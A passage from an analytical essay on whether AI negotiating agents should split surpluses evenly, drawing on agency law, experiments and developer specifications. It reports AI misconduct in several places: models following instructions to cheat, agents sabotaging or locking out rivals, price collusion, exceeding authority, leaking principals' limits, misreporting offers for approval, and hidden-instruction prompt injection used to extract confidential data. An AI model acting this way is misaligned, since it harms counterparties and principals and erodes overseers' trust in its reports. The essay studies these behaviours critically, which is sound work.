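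Aguirre and colleagues also accept limits on loyalty. In an example they discuss from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a user has accidentally booked a twentieth-anniversary dinner with his wife and a dinner with a visiting secretary-general on the same evening. His assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues reply that a truly loyal assistant would show the same regard for others as its user does. More advanced assistants could let users choose how much weight to give other people's interests, with a required minimum.

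That minimum regard for others would prevent wasteful harm without requiring equal shares. Suppose the delegate counts each dollar the other side gains or loses as worth 20 cents to its user. It would refuse to earn the user $1 by costing somebody else $10, because the harm would count as $2. That rules out delaying the plane. But it would never hand over a dollar just to even out the shares, because the gift would cost the user $1 and count for only 20 cents. With any weight below 1, the delegate would keep as much of the surplus as it could get.

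Even a test built directly on agency law can let an agent be generous to the other side. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) turns the duties of a human agent into automatic checks on negotiations over matters such as refunds, deposits and second-hand sales. An agent fails the loyalty check only if it accepts terms worse than its principal's limit. It could pass by selling the car with the $12,000 limit for $12,001, although the owner would hardly call that loyal if the buyer had been ready to pay $14,000. Liu reports the gain above the limit separately.

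Much of the disloyalty Liu found has little to do with kindness. Across 17 models, 48 per cent of agreements broke at least one duty of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. Depending on the model, agents accepted terms beyond the principal's limit in 1 to 26 per cent of negotiations and revealed the limit in 2 to 80 per cent.

### Consent and notice

A principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal. The American Law Institute requires the agent to first disclose every fact that it knows, or should know, would affect the principal's decision. The consent must also cover a particular act, or a type of act that the principal could expect in the ordinary course of things. DeMott compares it to consent to being touched or harmed, which requires actual willingness, not just entering the relationship. By this standard, a user who clicks "I agree" on an app's terms of service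 hasn't agreed to give strangers half of a surplus. The user may never find out that this happened, since participants in Project Deal rated the weaker model's deals as highly as the stronger one's.

This argument applies to any default, because no default has the user's consent. Users haven't agreed to take 80 per cent, which some would be ashamed to do, any more than they have agreed to an even split. The argument is really a case against making the choice without asking the user. A delegate could say before it starts, "I plan to offer half. A lower offer would probably earn you more, but the other side might refuse it. Which do you prefer?" One answer could cover many later deals of the same type. In Liu's negotiations, asking the principal used only one of the agent's ten turns.

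The usefulness of a question like this depends on how well the model predicts what the other side will accept. A model that predicts people will accept almost nothing would greatly overstate what its user loses by splitting evenly, and might persuade a fair-minded user to make a low offer that is rejected.

### A rule that nobody chose

Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that the duty of loyalty falls on the developer. Developers choose, maintain and can revise every feature of an assistant. Users can't inspect the training data or the tests, so they can't check whose interests the assistant serves. In Lange's account, a special duty arises when one party undertakes to act for another and the other reasonably relies on that undertaking. A developer can undertake this just by building an assistant that presents itself as acting for the user. The developer can then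 break its duty even if no user comes to harm.

Lange thinks that training on human ratings can create a conflict of loyalty if the developer uses it to raise satisfaction or keep customers. If the same training also causes imposed fairness, delegates may be giving away users' money without anyone having decided that they should, and the amount would change with each new version of the model.

But unplanned rules aren't always bad. Nobody enacted the custom of splitting a restaurant bill, and most people who follow it are content with it. They can also refuse to follow it, whereas someone bargaining through an AI agent can refuse only if the agent obeys instructions to bargain differently. The objection is therefore strong only if the agent keeps splitting the difference after its user tells it not to.

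Lange's claim that developers choose every feature also needs qualifying. A developer has chosen the offers its model makes, in the ordinary sense, only if it saw measurements of them and shipped the model anyway. And Lange leaves open who owes the duty when people run an open model on their own computers.

### Who ends up paying

An even split also ignores what each side can afford to lose. Suppose a tenant and a landlord disagree about $400 of a deposit. With patient bargaining the tenant could recover $320, but the tenant's AI agent settles for $200. The $120 difference might buy the tenant more than a week's food, while the landlord, who owns 200 flats, would barely notice it.

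A landlord's agent with the same habit would give money away to tenants in the same way. The two effects could in principle balance out, but a landlord with 200 deposits to settle each year has good reason to test an agent and replace it if it gives money away, while a tenant will probably use whatever comes with their phone. If agents stay generous only where nobody checks, their generosity is likely to move money from people with less time and expertise to people with more. Aguirre and colleagues have a related worry that loyal assistants may be most easily available to people who can pay for them.

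This objection depends on who uses delegates. If a large company's agent hires cleaners who negotiate for themselves, a habit of even splits helps the cleaners, and training it out would help the company. Making every delegate bargain hard would help poor people who have a delegate and hurt those who face one, so it wouldn't favour poor people as a group. A delegate that favoured whichever side was poorer would have to judge how well off both sides were, and its principal might disagree with the judgement or with the aim.

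### The person outside the brief

A fairness norm could protect people like the cleaners, who have no say in the company's instructions to its agent and usually can't see them. The agent doesn't get tired, and it can use what the company has learned from thousands of other negotiations. A habit of offering half would protect the cleaners even if they didn't know what the company was willing to pay.

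Still, a cleaner who has no say in the agent's brief can refuse its offer, make a counter-offer or use a delegate of their own. But they often can't check whether the agent is telling the truth, or turn down work they badly need. Honesty rules and employment law address those weaknesses more directly than a rule about dividing the surplus, and honesty doesn't require the company to hand over money to a cleaner who could easily find other clients.

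### Delegation and dishonesty

People may also be willing to get a machine to do what they wouldn't do themselves. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 13 experiments. In the basic task, participants saw a die roll in private, reported the number and earned that many US cents. They did this ten times and could cheat by reporting higher numbers than they saw.

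Some participants reported the die rolls themselves. Others had a program report them, which they controlled by writing down what to report for each number on the die, choosing one of three sets of examples for the program to learn from, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How the participant reported | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
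| Through explicit rules | About 75% |
| Through a choice of examples | About 50% |
| Through the dial | About 15% |

The figures were almost the same in two experiments. In one, the researchers assigned each of 597 people a method. In the other, with 801 people, those offered a program could still report in person, and about half used the program. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how morally hard it is to cheat with each method. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" is plainly giving an instruction to lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can avoid spelling that out.

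The methods also differed in how easy it was to end up with a dishonest program. Only one of the three sets of examples was completely honest, so a careless choice would often count as cheating. But carelessness can't explain the whole pattern, because three-quarters of the participants who wrote rules chose the only honest combination out of 46,656.

The researchers then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a machine. By the writers' own description, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people asked for no more of it from machines than from humans. But the human and machine agents responded to the instructions differently. The researchers recruited 975 more people to act as human agents, rewarded them financially for following instructions, and gave the same job to GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. They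 also ran a second task in which participants reported earnings subject to a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross.

Across the two tasks, human agents obeyed roughly 25 to 40 per cent of instructions to cheat as much as possible. The models obeyed about 95 per cent of such instructions in the die task and 60 per cent in the tax task. In the tax task, people also intended machines to declare slightly less income (82.9 per cent) than human agents (85.0 per cent).

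This is probably the best evidence for some kind of safeguard. A human agent can protect people whom the principal is willing to cheat by refusing on grounds of conscience. If software replaces that agent and does as it is told, the protection disappears. A built-in concern for the other side would restore some of it.

A habit of even splits would be a poor replacement, however, because the human agents were refusing to lie, not protecting anyone's equal share. Generosity and honesty don't reliably go together in models either. Llama 3.3, which was generous with its own money in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, obeyed 79 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully on the die rolls.

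Köbis and colleagues also tried to make the models more honest by adding warnings to the prompts. These ranged from a general reminder about fairness and integrity to an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls. The ban worked best when added to the end of the user's request. It greatly reduced cheating but usually didn't eliminate it, and a developer would have to write a separate ban for every task. GPT-4 responded to the warnings much better than the three newer models did. All four models are now old, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

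Users may not want an agent with scruples, either. In a further experiment, principals chose an agent after seeing each candidate's past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. If customers choose negotiating agents in the same way, a developer that protects counterparties could lose business to one that doesn't.

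### Two delegates and a surplus of 100

Another argument for a built-in norm is that hard bargaining can hurt the people who ask for it. In a simple example, delegates A and B divide a surplus of 100, and each is either an even-splitter or a hard bargainer. An even-splitter offers half but gives way if the other side insists on more. A hard bargainer demands 80 and never gives way. Each cell shows what A's principal gets, then what B's principal gets.

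| | B is an even-splitter | B is a hard bargainer |
|---|---|---|
| **A is an even-splitter** | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| **A is a hard bargainer** | 80, 20 | 0, 0 |

The two sides share the full 100 as long as at least one of them will yield. As a group, principals do well if they all use even-splitters. But anyone who faces an even-splitter can get 80 instead of 50 by switching to a hard bargainer, which leaves the other principal with 20.

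If a fraction p of all delegates are hard bargainers, the average payoffs are:

even-splitter: 50(1 − p) + 20p = 50 − 30p

hard bargainer: 80(1 − p) = 80 − 80p

Hard bargaining scores higher than yielding until p, the share of delegates that bargain hard, reaches 0.6, where both average 32 points. If principals keep switching to whichever scores higher, 60 per cent of delegates end up as hard bargainers. Two hard bargainers then meet in 36 per cent of negotiations, and those negotiations fail. Principals average 32 points each, though they would all get 50 if every delegate yielded, and none can improve their own result by switching back to yielding. A developer that built yielding into every delegate, and didn't let users remove it, would make the average principal 18 points better off.

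Some experiments show this kind of loss. In the study by de Melo and colleagues, sellers who trained an agent reached about half as many deals as those who negotiated in person. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers assigned three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents soon began to sabotage each other's work, sometimes by locking the others out of the system. Most runs with two older Claude models ended by force or never settled, while 98 per cent of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

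But the conclusion depends heavily on the zeros in the table. In Liu's benchmark, a scripted agent that never conceded reached a deal in only 3 per cent of negotiations, but Liu had programmed the counterparties to walk away from repeated demands they couldn't accept. Agents that bargain hard usually concede something before a deal collapses. In the experiment by Bergemann and colleagues, o3 was told to bargain hard and still closed 98 per cent of possible deals as a buyer.

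Suppose two hard bargainers agree on an even split 98 per cent of the time. Each then averages 49 points instead of zero. Hard bargaining now scores higher than even splitting against both kinds of opponent, with 80 rather than 50 against an even-splitter and 49 rather than 20 against a hard bargainer. If every delegate bargains hard, each principal averages only 1 point less than if they all split evenly. Hard bargaining scores higher against both kinds whenever two hard bargainers agree more than 40 per cent of the time, because 40 per cent of 50 is 20, which is what an even-splitter gets against a hard bargainer. The case for making all delegates yield is therefore much weaker if hard bargainers usually reach a deal.

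A delegate can bargain well without either yielding or refusing to move. Another of Liu's scripted agents kept its limit secret, supplied evidence that supported its claim and asked its principal before accepting a doubtful offer. It reached a deal in 82 per cent of its negotiations and captured 70 per cent of the best gain available, compared with 32 per cent for the best language model. Liu wrote this agent with some knowledge of how the benchmark works, so its results show what is possible rather than what to expect.

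### Offering half and insisting on it

A third kind of delegate offers half and refuses to take less. It gets 50 against even-splitters and others like itself, but nothing against a hard bargainer, from whom an even-splitter would get 20. In a single deal, it never earns its principal more than an even-splitter would, and it sometimes earns less.

Delegates that insist on half give other people less reason to choose hard bargainers. When hard bargainers are rare, each gets 80 from an even-splitter and nothing from a delegate that insists on half. Bargaining hard then beats 50 only if even-splitters make up more than 62.5 per cent of the delegates it meets, since 62.5 per cent of 80 is 50. If at least 37.5 per cent of delegates insist on half, they therefore protect everybody, including principals whose delegates would have yielded.

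Each principal has a reason to leave the refusing to other people's delegates, because each time its own delegate refuses a hard bargainer, the principal loses 20 points. That reason disappears if the other side knows about the refusal in advance and can adjust. A hard bargainer that would get nothing by demanding 80 does better by asking for 50, so insisting on half benefits the delegate's own principal.

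The generous models in earlier sections mostly don't behave like this. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, would accept about a tenth of the total. A delegate that concedes without insisting on anything gives a fair counterparty more than necessary and rewards a greedy one.

Counterparties can't count on this generosity either, because it varies so much between models, versions and prompts, and they usually can't tell which model a delegate runs on. To be a safeguard, it would have to be much more uniform, perhaps through developers' written rules.

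### When the agents get along too well

Goodwill between delegates can also work against their principals. In a plain division of money, the split itself can't hurt both principals, because whatever one loses the other gains. But both can lose when a deal has several parts. In the machine-time example, two friendly delegates that quickly settled on 5 hours each would miss the chance for A to take all 10 hours and pay B enough to leave both better off.

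Some of the truces in Anthropic's sabotage experiment also went against the principals' interests. In several runs, the agents held a contest to see whose version of the program performed best, and the losers gave up the job their users had given them, so the conflict ended without an equal split. This was probably better than further sabotage, and only one language could win anyway, but the users should have made that decision. In other runs, the agents did ask for a human to intervene. The contest wasn't especially fair either. In one run, an agent using the language Rust looked for measures of performance that would favour Rust while seeming neutral.

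In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents were loyal to their principals and considerate towards competitors at customers' expense. Between three and eight agents, each aiming to maximise its own profit, sold goods that cost them all the same amount. When they could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even when they couldn't talk, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

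Similar agents don't always cooperate, however. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. A developer can't assume that copies of a model will treat each other well just because they would all benefit.

### Honesty, advantage and equal shares

People who call a fairness norm a safeguard may mean that the delegate won't deceive the other side, won't exploit their ignorance or need, or will give them an equal share of the gain. The car sale shows how much these protections differ. The owner will accept $12,000, and the buyer will pay up to $14,000.

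The owner's delegate would deceive the buyer if it invented a rival offer of $13,900. It would exploit his ignorance if it realised he didn't know about an old crash and didn't tell him. It would exploit his need if it raised the price because it learned that he would lose his job without a car by Monday. If it does none of these things and sells the car for $13,800, the owner gains $1,800 and the buyer gains $200, and only a rule requiring equal gains would forbid that price.

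An equal split doesn't provide the other protections either. The delegate could lie about the crash and sell the car for $13,000, halfway between the two limits. If the buyer would have paid only $11,000 for a car with that history, there was no surplus to share, and he has lost $2,000 on a deal that looks even.

Splitting the gains equally can even raise the price for people in greater need. Suppose a driver breaks down at night on an empty road. Towing the car costs the tow company $100, the usual price is $200, and the driver would pay up to $1,000. The surplus is $900, so an equal split puts the price at $550. If the driver were desperate enough to pay $2,000, the price would rise to $1,050. A rule against exploiting need would keep the price near $200, although the driver would then get most of the surplus.

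The rule about ignorance also needs a limit. Nearly every negotiation depends on each side not knowing how far the other will go, and the American Law Institute's rules forbid an agent to use or pass on a principal's confidential information for somebody else's purposes. In Liu's benchmark, one sentence revealing the principal's limit cut the scripted agent's gain from 70 per cent of the best available to nothing. A workable rule would cover facts about the thing for sale, such as the crash, and leave price limits private. The delegate could decline to name the owner's limit without lying about it.

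With the three protections separated, the arguments on each side turn out to support different things:

| Argument | Not deceiving | Not exploiting ignorance or need | Equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The counterparty has no say in the brief | Supports it, since they can't check what the agent tells them | Supports it, especially if they can't afford to refuse | Weak support if they can go elsewhere |
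| Delegation makes people less scrupulous | Direct experimental support | Plausible, but the die and tax tasks didn't test it | No support |
| Deals fail if everybody bargains hard | Little bearing | Little bearing | Supports some willingness to concede |
| The agent owes loyalty | No conflict where the lie would be unlawful | Conflicts if the principal lawfully wants the advantage | Conflicts unless the principal wants to be fair |
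| The user didn't consent and may not notice | Weak objection | Moderate objection | Strong objection, until the agent asks |

The risk of a failed deal is a reason to concede something, but not necessarily half. If every delegate knew that the seller always gets 60 per cent, negotiations would succeed just as often. An even split has the practical advantage of being easy to think of and not depending on who is selling.

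Honesty can also cost the principal money. The invented rival offer might have earned the car's owner several hundred dollars. But an agent's duty to follow instructions covers only lawful ones, so refusing to commit fraud doesn't breach it. Bluffing about how low the owner will go is often legal, and an agent that won't bluff gives up a tactic the owner could have used in person. That is a loss for the owner, but many owners would probably accept it more readily than an agent that routinely gives away half the surplus.

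The hardest cases involve the other party's need, because taking advantage of it is often lawful and principals disagree about whether it is decent. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that an advanced assistant could ask its user to reflect when a request seems to go against the user's own morals. The delegate selling the car could tell its owner that the buyer will lose his job without a car by Monday, that he would probably pay another $500, and that it will ask for the extra $500 only if she wants it to.

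## Who sets the limits

The car's owner can decide about the extra $500 only if someone has designed her agent to ask her. Her instructions, the model's training, or a law against the higher price could also settle the question. The owner knows what she wants but not how the model tends to bargain. The developer can measure that but knows nothing about her. Legislators don't know what she wants or how the model bargains, but they can bind every developer at once.

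### A brief for the car sale

A lowest price is the easiest limit to set, but it prevents only the worst deals. A fairness preference is harder to write down. "Split the gain equally" is little use to a delegate that doesn't know the buyer's limit, because it can't tell how big the gain is. The owner can instead name a price at which she would be happy to stop. Her brief might look like this:

| Part of the brief | What the owner writes |
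|---|---|
| Opening price | List the car at $15,000. |
| Lowest price | Never sell for less than $12,000, and don't reveal this figure. |
| Approval | Ask me before you accept anything between $12,000 and $13,000. |
| Fairness | If somebody offers $13,000 or more, take it and don't push for extra. |
| Conduct | Don't invent other buyers. Mention the crash. Don't charge more because somebody is desperate. |
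| Report | Send me every offer from both sides, with the time of each. |

Most of these lines are numbers or plain prohibitions because, in the experiments described earlier, numbers and goals seemed to affect agents more than requests about manner did. The stopping price is only a rough substitute for a fair share. The owner and the buyer each gain $1,000 if the buyer's limit is $14,000, but the buyer gains only $200 if his limit is $13,200. An owner who cares only about money would replace the stopping price with "keep going until the buyer stops raising his offer".

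Few people would think of all this unprompted. An interview like the one Anthropic used in Project Deal could also include questions about the price at which the user would be happy to stop bargaining and the tactics they would be embarrassed to learn about afterwards. "Do you want to be fair?" would be a worse question, because most people would probably say yes, including some who would happily take $13,900.

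### Approvals and reports

No interview can anticipate everything, so the delegate sometimes has to ask during the negotiation. Asking is worthwhile if

p × g > c

where p is the chance that the user would refuse the deal, g is the average gain from refusing (allowing for buyers who walk away), and c is the nuisance of having to answer. If the owner would turn down $12,900 a quarter of the time, and her refusals brought in $200 more on average, asking would be worth $50. For a $10 lamp, the same chance of refusing might be worth 25 cents.

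Approval protects the user only if the agent describes the deal accurately. Liu found that agents sometimes asked their principal to approve an amount that the other side hadn't offered. One model did so in 27 per cent of negotiations, while none of the other 16 exceeded 7 per cent. Software could avoid this by copying the figure from the other side's offer instead of relying on the model's summary.

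A more basic problem with reporting what the delegate gave up is that the delegate never learns the buyer's limit, so it can't tell the owner that she lost $700. It can give her clues, such as a buyer who accepted within seconds or a price that the delegate lowered before anyone had refused it. An automatic log of offers is better for this than the model's own account, since models' explanations can leave out what influenced them. A dealer with a log of 200 sales could spot a pattern of needless concessions, but somebody who sells one car every eight years would have to rely on the developer or on somebody else's tests.

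### What the developers have written

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, and the company uses it in training. It distinguishes principals, whom Claude should act for, from other people whose interests Claude should give weight to. In a negotiation, Anthropic wants Claude to be "honest and considerate toward the other party" but "without representing their interests".

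An even split that nobody requested seems to go beyond this. A delegate that tells the buyer about the crash is being honest, but one that gives him half the gain because he deserves it is representing his interests. Giving his interests some weight doesn't produce an even split either, as the earlier example with a weight of 20 cents showed.

The constitution allows Claude to split evenly as a guess about what the user wants. Anthropic wants Claude to act on the most plausible reading of a request, and someone who asks how to split $100 with a stranger may well want to be fair. But Anthropic also wants Claude to ask about genuine ambiguities and to respect users' decisions about their own affairs. A delegate that kept splitting evenly after its user told it to stop would violate the constitution.

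A delegate takes instructions from users and also from the companies that build products on Claude, which Anthropic calls operators. Operators can change Claude's default behaviour, and users may be unable to see how. A second-hand marketplace that earns a fee on each sale might tell every agent to look for deals that suit both sides. Claude is supposed to follow an unexplained instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, though less readily if it could do harm. Anthropic gives users some protections that operators can't remove, but an instruction to keep deals fair sounds harmless, so Claude would probably follow it. A user might then blame the model for a concession that resulted from the marketplace's instruction.

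Anthropic generally prefers judgement to fixed rules, partly because it believes that training a narrow behaviour often changes how a model behaves elsewhere. If so, training a model to follow a rule like "always offer half" might make it less attentive to its users in general. But if delegates rely on judgement, nobody can predict what they will concede. Anthropic accepts that firm rules make more sense when not having them would encourage manipulation. Bargaining is a good candidate for such rules, because the other side gains whenever it talks a delegate into conceding.

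OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) combines some fixed rules with defaults that users or developers can override. It lists misaligned goals among the main risks, such as an assistant that deletes all of a user's files when asked to clean up the desktop. An agent that splits the surplus evenly when its user wanted as much money as possible makes a milder mistake of the same type.

For people other than the user, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier edition, states the aim of preventing "serious harm to our users or others". A buyer who pays $13,800 for a car he values at $14,000 hasn't suffered serious harm, so this aim doesn't require an even split. Offering half could still be an acceptable default under such a scheme if users could turn it off. OpenAI updated the Spec on 18 August 2026, but the main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other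 matters, such as teenagers and false premises.

Neither company promises that its models behave as described. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may fall short of the constitution, and OpenAI describes the Spec as partly a target. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) announced a set of tests that measure how well models follow the Spec. A developer with similar tests could also measure and publish the default offer its model makes on a user's behalf when the user states no preference.

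### Anthropic's consultation of lawyers

In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was seeking advice on how agents should negotiate (*Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals*). According to NDTV Profit's summary of the report, *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, two people familiar with the company's thinking said Anthropic wanted to learn how lawyers represent their clients while honouring fair outcomes. Anthropic declined to comment, so these details come from unnamed sources.

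The company is reportedly working on "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. It is also considering how often an agent should consult its user, and how an agent can judge whether another agent is reliable without becoming ever more suspicious.

Lawyers are an odd model for fair outcomes. A lawyer generally mustn't lie to the other side about the facts, but doesn't have to make sure it gets a fair share. A client who wants to be generous can say so. If Anthropic copied this arrangement, its delegates would be honest, keep their users' limits secret and leave generosity to the user, which is close to what the constitution already describes. If Anthropic wants agents to do more than this to protect fair outcomes, it would be moving towards a norm that the user didn't choose. It isn't clear from the news reports which it intends.

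Another proposal is a digitally signed document that verifies the user's instructions and aims and the rules the agent must follow. Realtid compares it to a power of attorney. It would let a buyer check that the agent has permission to sell the car, and let the owner prove afterwards what she had asked for. However, the document would have to hide the $12,000 limit from the buyer. And if the owner had signed only "get me a good deal", it would prove little because her instruction was vague.

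### Law in force

NDTV Profit also quotes Anthropic's statement from April 2026 that policy and legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf don't exist yet. But general law partly applies. Human agents owe the duties of loyalty and obedience described earlier, and Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, points to the French law of mandate in article 1984 of the Civil Code, which covers power given by one person to another. Since a language model isn't a person, a court would have to hold somebody else responsible for what the model agrees to.

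In a related American case, Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon argued that the agent had entered its store without permission, and a federal judge blocked the agent. Manchon (2026) reports in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* that an appeals court overturned that order on 4 August 2026. The court reasoned that the agent acts only when its user tells it to, so the user is the one accessing Amazon's computers. The underlying case continues.

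That ruling concerns access to a website, not how well an agent must bargain. If courts applied the same reasoning to prices, a user would probably have to honour an even split that she never asked for. She might then want compensation from whoever caused it, but it could be difficult to establish who that was. Manchon describes "functional innocence", in which responsibility disappears across a chain of decisions that are each defensible. In the car sale, raters might have preferred polite answers, the developer might have trained on their ratings, the marketplace might have asked for friendly service, and the owner might have written "a good price". None of them decided to give the buyer $1,000. Manchon argues that someone must be named in advance as responsible for what the system does.

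Software companies are sometimes held responsible for the prices their products help set. When the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software landlords used to set rents, it treated the company as a party to the coordination alongside the landlords. A proposed settlement from November 2025 would stop RealPage from using competitors' current private data in its models. But the case concerns coordination among rivals, which is a very different problem from a delegate that concedes too much to a buyer.

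Owens and Law note that American authorities can already use laws against unfair and abusive practices and laws that require companies to disclose endorsements. These laws suit an agent that steers shoppers towards a sponsor's products. They would probably apply to a generous agent only if its maker had misled users about it, for instance by advertising that it always gets the best price.

### Proposals

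The duties that Owens and Law propose for AI agents go further. In their example, an agent that books a holiday would have to find the cheapest flight that meets the traveller's criteria, even if another flight paid the agent's developer a bigger kickback. Owens and Law argue that if models are too opaque for developers to guarantee loyalty, that is a reason not to release the agents. Liu also cites several academic works that argue for designing AI agents as fiduciaries, which have a legal duty to put the client first.

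Such a duty would be harder to enforce against imposed fairness than against kickbacks. A kickback leaves a payment that an investigator can trace, but a needless concession can look like a necessary one, so an investigator would need the record of offers and some evidence of what the other side would have paid. The duty would also need careful wording, because if regulators took "the consumer's interest" to mean the lowest price, a delegate couldn't be generous even for a user who wanted it to be.

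Realtid describes another suggestion, from Anthropic's full report on Project Swap. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. Anthropic's researchers think AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. The duty to seek the best price works fairly well for shares, because other trades show what prices were available, but nothing comparable shows how much a particular buyer would have paid for a used car. The test of understanding is a more promising remedy for imposed fairness, because an agent that always splits evenly would fail it whenever the client wanted something else.

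### Authority and consent in SovereignNegotiation-Bench

Liu's benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, already tests some of what a certificate would have to cover. It has 252 situations, and each model plays every situation in its test set against seven tactics. The counterparty is a program with fixed rules, so every model faces the same opponent.

The simulated principal gives the agent two limits, much like those in the car owner's brief. The agent may accept a deal above the higher limit without asking, must ask about anything between the two, and must never go below the lower one. It also needs permission to share certain documents. In 30 per cent of the scenarios, the principal tightens the lower limit at the third turn. In 10 per cent, no acceptable deal exists and the agent should walk away. An agent succeeds only if it reaches the right outcome without breaching loyalty, authority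 or confidentiality.

A simple scripted agent succeeded 92 per cent of the time, while the 17 language models ranged from 6 to 75 per cent. The models exceeded their authority in 2 to 23 per cent of negotiations, either by accepting a deal they should have asked about or by sharing a protected document without permission. The most successful model, a version of Google's Gemma 4, exceeded its authority in 10 per cent. Of the deals the models made after the principal had tightened the limit, 13 per cent satisfied only the old limit.

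The most effective tactic on average was hiding an instruction in the counterparty's message, such as an order to confirm a passport number. This raised the rate of breaches by 16 percentage points, while false deadlines and invented legal limits had no significant effect. Agents may also use this tactic on one another. NDTV Profit reports that one agent in the research behind *Advancing AI Negotiations* tried it to get confidential information. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should treat such instructions as information, not commands, but Liu didn't test any Claude models.

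Liu also tried to make one model, Qwen3.5-9B, more faithful. Adding a checklist of fiduciary duties to its prompt didn't significantly change its success rate. Code that blocked unauthorised steps prevented nearly all unauthorised deals but didn't stop the model from revealing secrets. A law that only required developers to list an agent's duties in its prompt might therefore achieve little, although one small model is too little evidence to be sure. All 17 models Liu tested were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and ran with reasoning switched off or set low. The best commercial models may do much better.

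### What a test for imposed fairness would add

Liu scores the principal's gain separately from the duties:

gain = (v − r) / (v* − r)

Here v is the value of the deal, r is the principal's limit, and v* is the best that a faithful agent could get. If the best available price for the car is $14,000, a sale at $13,000 scores 0.5. The best language model scored 0.32, counting failed negotiations as zero, which is less than an even split would have scored. A norm of equal gains doesn't explain that score well. But the benchmark couldn't have identified such a norm, because the principal never says how fair they want to be and the agent doesn't know how much the other side would pay.

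A test for imposed fairness would have to supply both facts. Suppose the delegate knows that the buyer will pay up to $14,000, and the researcher changes only the brief or who benefits from a lower price. The table shows roughly what three kinds of delegate would charge:

| Condition | Delegate that follows the brief | Delegate that wants equal gains | Delegate that halves by habit |
|---|---|---|---|
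| "Get as much as you can" | $14,000 | $13,000 | $13,000 |
| The same brief, but nobody benefits from a lower price | $14,000 | $14,000 | $13,000 |
| "Make sure we both gain equally" | $13,000 | $13,000 | $13,000 |
| "He's a friend, so let him have most of the gain" | $12,300 | $13,000 | $13,000 |

In the second condition, the researcher could tell the delegate that the buyer is a program that deletes any money it doesn't spend. A delegate that concedes equally to a person and to this program is probably just halving numbers, while one that concedes only to the person behaves as if it cares about the buyer's gain.

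The last condition covers an owner who is more generous than the norm requires. Imposing the norm on her costs the buyer money, and she still doesn't get what she wanted. The test should therefore count departures from the brief in both directions. Liu's scripted counterparty would suit this test because it follows the same rules every time. But Liu ran each scenario only once per model. Because models vary from run to run, the researcher would have to repeat each condition many times before attributing a price difference to the brief.
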